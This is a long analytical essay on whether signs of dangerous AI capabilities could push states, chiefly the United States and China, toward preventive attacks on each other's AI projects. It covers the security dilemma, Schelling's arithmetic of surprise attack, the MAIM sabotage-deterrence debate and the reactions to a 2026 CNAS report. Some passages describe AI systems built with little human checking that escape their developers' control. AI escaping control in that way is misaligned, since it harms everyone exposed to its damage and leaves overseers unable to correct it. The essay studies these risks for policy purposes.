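# Could Evidence of Dangerous AI Capabilities Trigger Preemptive Escalation Between States?

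## Preemptive attack, preventive attack and the security dilemma

States have sometimes attacked a rival because they expected it to become more dangerous later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for this reason, and the same reasoning was a large part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. Analysts now ask whether progress in artificial intelligence could give governments a similar motive, especially those of the United States and China. They worry about escalation, a move to more severe hostile action, which can range from spying through sabotage and cyberattacks to armed force.

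Much of the discussion concerns AI that is more general than any earlier machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all of them. Definitions vary. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, asks only for human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, sets a higher bar in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*: the system must also be able to improve itself without help. A government deciding how alarmed to be should care about the difference, because a machine that builds its own successor is a much bigger problem than one that does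 an analyst's job. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so official American statements need careful reading.)

Suppose a government receives two intelligence reports about a rival's leading laboratory. According to one, the laboratory has a model that can do AI research with almost no human help, and according to the other, the model can break the codes that protect the government's military communications.

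The code-breaking report is immediately alarming because a rival that reads military traffic can learn where forces are and what orders they have, and it learns more with every week of delay. The danger in the research report builds more slowly. If the model speeds up research, and the faster research yields a better model, a lead of a few months could widen until nobody can close it. Mueller lists what AGI's advocates expect the winner to gain: military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defenses that hold even against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A leader who believed even half of that list might decide that this is the last good time to act.

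The government also has good reasons to wait. The reports may be wrong, or they may describe a capability that works in a demonstration but not in the field. The RAND researcher's essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that even with good intelligence, there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A model that does 60 percent of a laboratory's research would look much the same from outside as one that does 90 percent. An attack could start a war with a nuclear-armed state, and it might achieve little, since engineers can copy a trained model to another building or country. The government can instead change its codes, work to catch up, or steal the model. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans develop the technology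 first, expecting China to put it to better use.

A government may fear that a rival will use a powerful AI against others, or that the rival will lose control of one and it will do damage nobody ordered. Discussions often conflate these fears, but they have different consequences. The first depends on the rival's intentions as well as its technology, and few governments would bomb an ally over a code-breaking model. The second hardly depends on intentions, since careless engineers are as dangerous in a well-meaning state as in a hostile one. It also gives the two sides a shared problem to discuss, because an uncontrolled system would presumably endanger its own builders as well. But a government that responds to the first fear by speeding up its own AI development may make loss of control more likely. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition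 already pushes AI companies to cut corners on safety and security.

### Preemption and prevention

A state launches a preemptive attack to strike first when it believes a rival is about to attack. It launches a preventive attack when no attack by the rival is imminent, because it would rather fight now than let the rival grow stronger. Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in June 1967 is the standard example of preemption, and one of very few. Prevention was part of Germany's reasoning in 1914, when its leaders expected industrial growth to make Russia too strong to defeat, though they overestimated how fast Russia was growing.

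Before a preemptive attack, a government has to judge whether its rival has decided to attack, and it can look for evidence in existing forces and preparations already under way. Before a preventive attack, it has to forecast what the rival will be able to do, and will want to do, some years from now. As Mueller notes, a preemptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually is not. That gives officials a reason to prefer the word "preemptive", and after 2001 American officials stretched it to cover both. According to the foreword of a monograph on the subject by the strategist Colin Gray, officials and many analysts have confused the two, although only prevention is controversial.

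Writers on AI also call preventive attacks preemptive. A commentary in The Dispatch (2025) describes one position in the AGI debate as a policy of "military preemption" to ensure that no one can build such a system. No one in that scenario is about to attack, so the policy is preventive. Mueller states that preventive attack is the path to conflict most relevant to an AGI race. CNAS wants American officials to rehearse for this case by playing through a scenario in which they must decide when and how to keep China from reaching AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. The first motive could lead even a state that is already ahead to attack to keep its lead.

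In practice, preventive and preemptive attacks are harder to tell apart when a chance to act is about to disappear. A threat may be years away while a government has only weeks to stop it, which is how Israel saw the Iraqi reactor. AI could create the same time pressure. Sabotage that would work today may fail once a laboratory has copied its model to many sites or used it to strengthen its own computer security. A state that attacked before then would still have a preventive motive, but it would be acting with the urgency of preemption.

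One side's preventive plans can also give the other side a motive for preemption in the strict sense. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was preparing to wreck their leading laboratory, a Chinese strike on the American forces involved would be preemptive, because it would respond to an expected attack. The same would be true if the roles were reversed. This is probably the most likely way for strict preemption to enter an AI race, and using the two terms loosely hides how a preventive threat can lead to a preemptive response.

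"Attack" here covers a wide range of acts, of which espionage is the mildest. Most governments treat espionage as ordinary competition, although an intruder who can copy a laboratory's files can often damage them too. The more serious acts Mueller lists are cyberattack, sabotage, assassination, coercive threats, psychological warfare and conventional military strikes, particularly by long-range missiles. The targets could be data centers, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves, or the researchers and investors behind them. He sorts these options by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. No state could bombard American data centers anonymously, but a corrupted training run might pass for an engineering failure. A state that expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear retaliation, so covert acts are harder to deter than missile strikes, even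 though their effects are usually smaller. They can still escalate into a larger conflict if the victim discovers them.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the best-known account of how this happens. His examples include the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. States rarely have measures as harmless as a householder's window bars, which alarm only criminals. A state's present leaders also cannot fully reassure other states by promising to behave, because they cannot bind their successors.

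Jervis then identified two variables to explain why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, which he considered in terms of both money and timing. If a dollar spent on defense more than offsets a dollar the rival spends on offense, the two sides can probably avoid an arms race. If each side, with its existing forces, would do better to attack than to absorb the other's attack, any crisis may turn into a war. The second variable is whether others can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself in ways that others can see are defensive. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

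| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | World 1, "doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 comes close. | World 2: the dilemma remains, but states can be secure side by side. Most periods of history come close. |
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look different** | World 3: no dilemma, but aggression can pay. Peaceful states get a warning when others arm for attack. | World 4, "doubly stable": aggressors reveal themselves and have little to gain. |

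Between nuclear powers, the severity of the security dilemma depends heavily on their weapons. World 1 would exist if each side aimed vulnerable missiles at the other's vulnerable missiles and both knew it. World 4 would exist if both sides relied on missile submarines that nobody could find, and neither took limited nuclear war seriously. A submarine's missiles are of little use for destroying other submarines, so each side could build as many submarines as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

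The second variable leaves only Worlds 1 and 2 for AI, because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so checking on a rival would require looking into its military and economic secrets. The same data center can train a coding assistant or a tool for breaking into networks.

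Choosing between them is harder, because the balance of offense and defense may differ from one kind of fighting to another. James Fearon, in the same collection, guesses that AGI would favor the defense on land, because better surveillance and targeting would do more harm to attackers, who have to cross open ground. Cyber operations could favor the offense. A state that could disable its rival's command systems while finding every intrusion into its own would have a large advantage, at least for a while, though Fearon says he does not know whether this is realistic. He adds that if both sides had such tools, neither could be sure its own systems would work when needed, which might make both more reluctant to start a conflict.

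Jervis defined the offensive advantage in terms of destroying armies and taking territory. In an AI race, the equivalent question is whether a state can disable a rival's project more easily than the rival can protect it. Mueller's evidence suggests that AI projects are easy to damage but hard to stop. An AI industry offers many points of entry, some attacks cost very little, and a defender who leaves a few weak points open may have wasted the money spent on protecting the rest. But crippling something as large as the American AI industry with missiles or bombs would take much more than a few small strikes.

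World 2 therefore seems the better fit for now, though cyber operations are the main reason for doubt. But leaders act on the world they think they are in. In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis judged that Europe would have been in World 4 if its leaders had understood the available technology. Instead, they believed that whoever moved first would win, and they mobilized accordingly. A government convinced that AI is about to give someone a decisive first strike would feel the pressures of World 1 even if engineers knew it was not.

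### Reciprocal fear and the decision to strike

Those pressures are strongest when each side suspects that the other is thinking along the same lines. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined whether such suspicion could lead two rational opponents into a war that neither wanted. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but either may still shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

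A simplified form of the argument gives a rule. Let peace cost nothing, let striking first cost *a*, and let being struck cost *b*, which is larger. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that the rival is about to strike. If the state strikes, it pays *a* whatever the rival had in mind. If it waits, it pays *b* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, so waiting costs *pb* on average. Striking is the cheaper choice when *pb* is greater than *a*, that is, when

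*p* > *a*/*b*.

If *a* = 40 and *b* = 100, the threshold is 0.4. A state that puts the chance of attack at 0.3 expects to lose 30 by waiting and 40 by striking, so it waits. At 0.5, it expects to lose 50 by waiting, so it strikes, even though it believes there is an even chance that the rival was not planning to attack.

Now suppose the state has dispersed and protected the rival's likely targets, so that its loss from being struck would be only 50. The threshold rises to 0.8. At an estimate of 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is now 25, and the report that justified an attack before no longer does, even though nothing about the rival has changed.

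Schelling describes the same comparison as a choice between two possible mistakes. A state should weigh the loss from attacking a rival that would not have attacked (40 in the first example) against the extra loss from waiting when the rival does attack (100 minus 40, or 60). The state strikes once the odds of an attack by the rival exceed 40 to 60, which is again a probability of 0.4.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. In this arithmetic, it is complete when being struck is no worse than striking, because then attacking is never the better choice, however likely a state thinks it is to be attacked. Jervis made a similar point when he wrote that states that a surprise attack cannot destroy "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace." *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,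 2026) applies the idea to AI and recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, whatever course the race takes.

Schelling found that mutual suspicion need not build until two frightened states attack each other, though he had expected something like that. In one of his examples, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking for no good reason, through error or madness. The outcome depends on whether that chance is high enough by itself to make attacking the better choice. When it is 20 percent, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back, and worrying about the other side's worries doesn't change that. When it is 80 percent, attacking is worth 0.1 and holding back 0.04, so both attack at once.

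The spiral can return if fear makes each man more likely to shoot and his visible nervousness frightens the other. Schelling also found a version that requires only an imperfect warning system, not fear. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. When a government thinks an attack has become more likely, it sensibly tells the crew to sound the alarm on less evidence, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. The rival sees that it is in more danger and lowers its own standard of evidence. Depending on the numbers, the process may settle down or keep escalating.

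Governments watching each other's AI laboratories are more like the radar crews than Schelling's players, who knew each other's payoffs and basic likelihood of attacking. Here, a warning sign is any observation that makes a state think it more likely that a rival's AI is close to a dangerous capability, such as a large purchase of chips or a sudden silence from researchers who used to publish. An agency that treats more of these observations as alarming will miss fewer real advances but raise more false alarms.

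The rule *p* > *a*/*b* must be adapted for a preventive attack. The estimate *p* becomes the chance that the rival will obtain the capability and do serious harm with it, and *b* becomes the loss from that harm. Unlike the householder on the stairs, a government can usually wait a month and reassess, which has value in itself, and it can bargain in the meantime, as formal models of preventive war allow. The attack may also fail. Suppose a strike brings a loss of 40, *b* is 100, and the strike has only an even chance of stopping the project. Because the strike removes only half of the expected harm, the state should attack only if *p* is above 0.8, compared with 0.4 if the strike were certain to work.

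## The case that rivals would disable a threatening AI project

An attack is easier to justify when it takes little effort and is likely to work, and the best-known argument about AI sabotage depends on both being true. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predicted that any great power would disable a rival's AI project to keep the rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would use a cyberattack if that was enough and perhaps strike data centers if it was not. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals threaten to disable any AI project that aims at dominance. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition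 in which either side could destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack.

The paper makes both a prediction and a recommendation, so critics and defenders have sometimes argued about different claims. Oscar Delaney separates the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. "Descriptive MAIM" is the claim that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone, which someone could believe and still dread. "Normative MAIM" is the claim that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under that threat, so people should try to bring it about.

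### Why a rival would act

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning for critics and newcomers, starting with what happens if the rival succeeds. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists and engineers could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, but they think the speed matters more than any particular weapon. At the extreme, the state might become able to destroy a nuclear-armed opponent without suffering retaliation. A promise from Washington to use its superintelligence peacefully would do little to reassure Russia.

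Failure could be just as bad. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the dangerous jump in capabilities to come from an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. The developer would give its systems wide freedom to design their successors, and hardly anyone would check the results. If it lost control, the damage would spread to other countries, so even allies would have reason for alarm.

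A rival can want the project stopped without first deciding whether it will work, but its reason matters. A government that mainly fears loss of control should want every attempt at recursive self-improvement stopped, including its own, whereas one that mainly fears domination can sabotage the leader while continuing its own program. The leader is unlikely to see that sabotage as a safety measure.

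Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are highly vulnerable to interference by rivals. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to get in. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its research.

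The possible actions, from least to most severe, are espionage, covert cyberattacks on training runs and data centers, physical sabotage, and open strikes on data centers and their power supply. Delaney also includes the use of nuclear weapons, but considers actions much less likely the more severe they are. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spy agencies and cyber commands need little justification for the mildest actions, because their job is to watch rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low.

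This is why MAIM's proponents regard it as the default situation, which needs no treaty. They are very probably right about espionage and cyber preparation, but their claim is less certain for the higher steps. An agency that has mapped a rival's data centers has shown that its government could attack them, but this doesn't establish that a president or party secretary would give the order.

Hendrycks and Khoja also don't think the default is safe if states leave it alone. They want governments to settle on an order of escalation, so that a small act of sabotage serves as a warning rather than starting a war. They say governments should tie any threat of sabotage to a specific security interest and keep discussing their redlines, the acts that would bring a response. Governments would later add verification, including checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

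They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation. This conflicts with the advice of Frelinger and Mueller, who want a more resilient American AI industry. By Schelling's reasoning, resilience makes waiting safer for the side that has it. But a rival that sees it will soon be unable to stop the project may decide to act while it still can. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how quickly the protection is added and what the rival thinks it is for.

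### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Like nuclear deterrence under mutual assured destruction (MAD), MAIM leaves each side vulnerable to the other, and knowing this is supposed to keep both from trying to win. Neither arrangement requires trust. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAD has worked for decades even though events have strained its textbook assumptions, such as rational leaders and forces that can survive a first strike. They see no reason to hold MAIM to a standard that MAD itself has trouble meeting.

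MAIM requires a state to act earlier than nuclear deterrence does. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, and a state with missiles hidden at sea can wait for one. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the danger arrives, based on a forecast of what a project will become, because waiting for proof may leave it too late. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. By the usual definitions it is prevention, because the rival is not about to attack anyone. The two would answer that a rival with sole access to superintelligence is an imminent threat whatever its plans.

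A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project avoids a credibility problem that long worried nuclear strategists. A country already in ruins gains nothing by retaliating, so its enemies might doubt that it would. A state that sabotages a project stops the development it fears, so it has a clear motive to carry out its threat.

However, the penalty under MAIM is much smaller than under MAD, so MAIM needs reliable sabotage, while MAD can tolerate considerable doubt about retaliation. In an invented example, superintelligence would be worth 100 to the state that builds it, and an attempt would require spending 10. If rivals would stop the attempt eight times in ten, the average return of 20 would still exceed the 10 spent. Sabotage would have to work more than nine times in ten before the attempt stopped being worthwhile. If the state instead risked a nuclear attack that would do 1,000 in damage,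 a 9 percent chance of that attack would cancel out the expected net gain of 90, even if nothing could stop the project.

Nuclear deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not, since the risk of losing a project deters a developer whether or not it could identify the culprit. They are right about the risk of loss, but they also want states to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A state will struggle to send a clear warning while keeping its role deniable, because if a training run fails for no visible reason, the rival's engineers will probably blame their own code.

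Under MAD, the superpowers protected their missiles and left their cities open to attack, whereas MAIM requires AI projects to stay open to attack and each state's means of sabotage to survive. Preserving those means may be hard, because a defender who finds an intrusion can cut off the saboteur's access, and the saboteur may not learn this until it tries to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the arrangement is temporary and hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

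### Replies to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that much of the criticism of MAIM applies to racing to superintelligence itself. Critics worried that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence, or that a sudden jump in capability would catch it off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both would make conflict more likely, but reply that this would be true even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer open preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders' projects or stealing their models.

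This argument defends the prediction well but supports the recommendation less. If the danger exists anyway, the recommendation depends on whether announcing and organizing the threats reduces it. A critic can accept everything Hendrycks and Khoja say about the race and still doubt that doing so would help.

Researchers at RAND and another critic, David Abecassis, doubted that the threat would deter a determined rival, since giving up a project is about as bad for a developer as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can still be useful against such a state, because it would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. If others threatened to respond to recursion in particular, it might choose a less dangerous method. And if it refused to negotiate and ignored several rounds of escalating sabotage, everyone would know what it intended. They also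 claim that in practice no state would keep racing against such a response regardless of the consequences. Their earlier points are persuasive, but this last claim is a guess, because no leader has faced that choice.

Critics also said that MAIM has no clear redlines. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that one redline is a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation without people. Abecassis objected that this process might take only days or weeks, too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier redlines if it were faster.

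Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a deterrent doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This example supports their argument less than it appears to, because an attacker who blacks out a country knows it has done something extreme, while a laboratory that automates a little more of its research each month may never think it has crossed a line. They do concede that "AGI" is too vague a threshold to shape expectations.

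Critics call threats of sabotage coercive. Proponents respond that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defense. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but governments built a strategy around nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the bomb could do.

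### Which premises are weakest

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the premises that the prediction requires. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur, and notes that the same reasoning works with the roles reversed. Each premise assumes that the ones above it hold.

| Premise | Delaney's probability | Main reasons for doubt |
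| --- | --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. | About 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China, and many influential people there doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence. |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. | About 60% | China fears retaliation, and gradual progress gives it no obvious moment to act. |
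| The United States backs down. | About 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move its work to hardened or scattered sites. |

Multiplying the three guesses gives roughly 25 percent. If each guess were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 percent. So even with the higher guesses, descriptive MAIM is less likely than not.

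Read literally, Delaney's figures imply a 42 percent chance that China attacks effectively, and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. The second figure, which Delaney does not calculate himself, matters more for the danger of escalation than the chance that MAIM works, because war is most likely, though not certain, in that case. It is also not much smaller than the chance that MAIM works.

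The premise about Chinese attacks looks the weakest. Cyberattacks between states are already common, so China could be willing to launch them, but they may not delay the American program by six months. Missiles might, but they would invite the retaliation that China fears. Delaney replies that China could escalate gradually and see how Washington reacted. He also notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, the motive might not be superintelligence. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that data centers may attract adversaries who simply want to harm a rival.

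China's decision to attack also depends on whether it expects the United States to back down. A firm American threat to retaliate would make sabotage less likely if China believed it. China could make the United States more likely to back down by offering to limit its own AI program at the same time. Washington could accept a mutual slowdown, and perhaps even present it as its own idea. It would probably escalate if China sabotaged American laboratories while racing ahead at home.

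It is harder to settle whether this outcome is desirable. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American dash to superintelligence without interference. The choice among them depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely engineers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who favors MAIM should want remote data centers with imperfect computer security, so that sabotage kills few people and rivals can see what is going on, while someone who favors the dash should want hardened data centers and a credible threat of severe retaliation.

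### Holding every side below a dangerous level

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a version of this idea called "Threat of Sabotage", in which AI development stays slow everywhere because any country that advanced too far would expect others to interfere. Some sabotage might occur, but the threat alone could be enough to keep development slow.

The arrangement requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, yet open enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage their work. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI projects are probably highly visible and vulnerable to sabotage as long as frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips. If developers found a way to train on far fewer chips, projects could become harder to detect and sabotage, and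 each side would be less sure what the other was doing.

They rate the regime's risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as medium. For a world with light regulation, close to the one that existed when they wrote, they rate the risk of war as medium and the risk of losing control as high. If they are right, threats of sabotage somewhat reduce the risk of losing control of AI but increase the risk of war. They don't recommend this trade-off. They would rather see states build the means to halt AI development together, and they are mainly interested in whether the sabotage regime could lead to that.

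The regime is mutual because a state that threatens sabotage faces the same threat itself. A state that practices unilateral prevention keeps its own program and attacks the other's. China could avoid attack under mutual deterrence by staying below a limit that also bound the United States, but under unilateral prevention it would have to accept permanent second place, which is much harder to ask of a nuclear power.

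### The Stokes report and the headlines

In September 2026, Washington had a public argument about unilateral prevention that began with *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS had published on August 27. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific program and a former national security official in the Obama administration. One of his nine recommendations is that American officials rehearse deciding when and how to step in against a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies, but he does not recommend bombing.

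The news coverage was blunter than the report. Collins (2026) presented it to technology readers under the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which attributed the advice to a "Former Obama Admin Official". The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was more accurate. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, but he only stipulates this for the sake of analysis. Stokes also weakens the case for any attack by arguing that AGI would not automatically bring dominance to the country that built it, and that AGI is not the guiding goal in China that it is in Silicon Valley.

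Still, the headlines had some basis. Stokes discusses options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including strikes before China has one. He writes that "cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation." According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, he calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. He was proposing that they prepare for a decision about attacking, which is more than a purely academic exercise but less than a call to attack.

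William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington, called it extremely reckless to attack data centers over how China might or might not use them in the future, and warned that doing so could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. This is in effect an objection to preventive attack in general, applied to a case where the future threat is unusually hard to predict.

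Chinese commentators mostly agreed with Hartung and went further. The news site Guancha (2026), in *"Utterly Reckless"*, accused Stokes of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The overseas Chinese site Huaqiao (2026), in *"Utterly Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes "Military Strikes" on Chinese Data Centers*, granted that a think tank's report is not a government decision but said that discussing such strikes openly still poisons the atmosphere. Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute told Kankan News, in *AI Expert: Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers Shows America Is Rattled* (2026), that AGI is a foundation for other technologies, like the internet, and that containing it like a nuclear weapon makes no sense. If Chinese leaders privately share this view, Delaney's premise that they would expect ruin from an American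 superintelligence is less plausible, but a public rebuttal of an American think tank is weak evidence of what they believe.

The harshest response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. In *If the US Strikes China's Data Centers, Hit Back at Its Homeland*, Hu (2026) argued that Stokes is not a lone eccentric, since people like him move between think tanks and government and he could soon be back in office. Hu wrote that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in Asia and against targets in the United States. He suggested using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, and seemed unconcerned that American radar operators could not tell it from a nuclear one in flight. He also wanted China to pass 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as quickly as possible. His stated aim was to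 prevent war by deterring the attack.

Talk of strikes is not strictly a warning sign, because it provides little evidence of how close American AI is to a dangerous capability. It is weak evidence that the United States would attack. A Chinese analyst might put the chance that Washington is seriously planning such strikes at 10 percent. She might also think a report like Stokes's has a 90 percent chance of appearing if Washington is planning them and a 70 percent chance if it is not, because Washington's think tanks write about nearly everything. Seeing the report should then raise her estimate to 12.5 percent. Evidence that the Pentagon had begun the assessment Stokes asked for should raise her estimate much more, since governments start such work less readily than think tanks propose it.

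Hu's essay suggests that real readers may adjust more than this. He takes the report as a sign of what an influential circle wants, and he urges Chinese think tanks to publish similar proposals. American analysts would then have to decide how much weight to give those proposals, and would face the same temptation to treat commentators as planners.

Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably welcome some of this talk, since they think rivals should tell each other what would provoke them. But a deterrent threat has to include a way to avoid the punishment, and in the public debate over Stokes's report, China's only way to avoid it was to give up AGI. The diplomatic channels he proposed would be a better place to discuss limits on both countries. The Taiwanese outlet i-Media noted in *US Think Tank Lists "Bombing China's AI Data Centers" as an Option* (2026) that Washington and Beijing were preparing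 their first formal talks on AI safety that same month.

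## The case that nuclear weapons and doubtful gains make attack unlikely

Arguments for stopping a rival's AI project by force usually assume that the first country with superintelligence could dominate all the others. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could dominate countries with nuclear weapons. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with well-protected nuclear forces could not be conquered even if only its rival had AGI. If so, losing the AI race would be damaging but survivable, and few governments would risk nuclear war to avoid it.

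Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from today's frontier models to superintelligence, because people have made sweeping military claims about all of them. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend much on when a particular capability arrives.

### Why a nuclear-armed state is hard to conquer

Until 1945, an attacker generally had to defeat a country's army before it could do the most harm to the population. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities even if it loses every battle. It doesn't need a large army or economy to do this, but it does need a secure second strike, meaning enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack and still reach their targets.

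North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, it would be nearly helpless against a determined major power. Its arsenal makes an invasion very unlikely. The United States has thousands more warheads, but the Kim family has kept building its own. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still can't make it do much. If an AI boom made the United States far richer, it would presumably still have difficulty coercing a nuclear-armed state.

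Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. A state with AGI would therefore struggle to coerce a nuclear power over anything vital to that power. War is still possible, though, and is more likely when both sides care a great deal, as they might over Taiwan.

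AGI could end this condition only by letting one state destroy all of another's nuclear weapons before launch, or stop nearly all of them after launch.

### Destroying every weapon at once

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, and the failures were independent, it would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent per target, that chance would rise to 82 percent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that something survives. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

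The attacker also couldn't know that its chance of success was 99.9 percent. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, whereas an AI that manages air traffic can learn from millions of flights. A simulation depends on guesses about the rival's decoys, procedures and equipment, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could tell a good estimate of success from a misleading one. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining so much sensor data may be beyond any computer, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

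The defender can make the problem harder, often cheaply, by building decoys, hanging netting over roads, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between routes, no AI can predict the choice. AI may help the defender too. A RAND report summarized in the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception and cyber resilience.

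Cyberattacks might disable a rival's command network without destroying its weapons. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and use printed code tables. Even a complete loss of command might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if Britain has been destroyed. Still, Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way AI might threaten command networks, and the hardest to assess.

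### Stopping every weapon in flight

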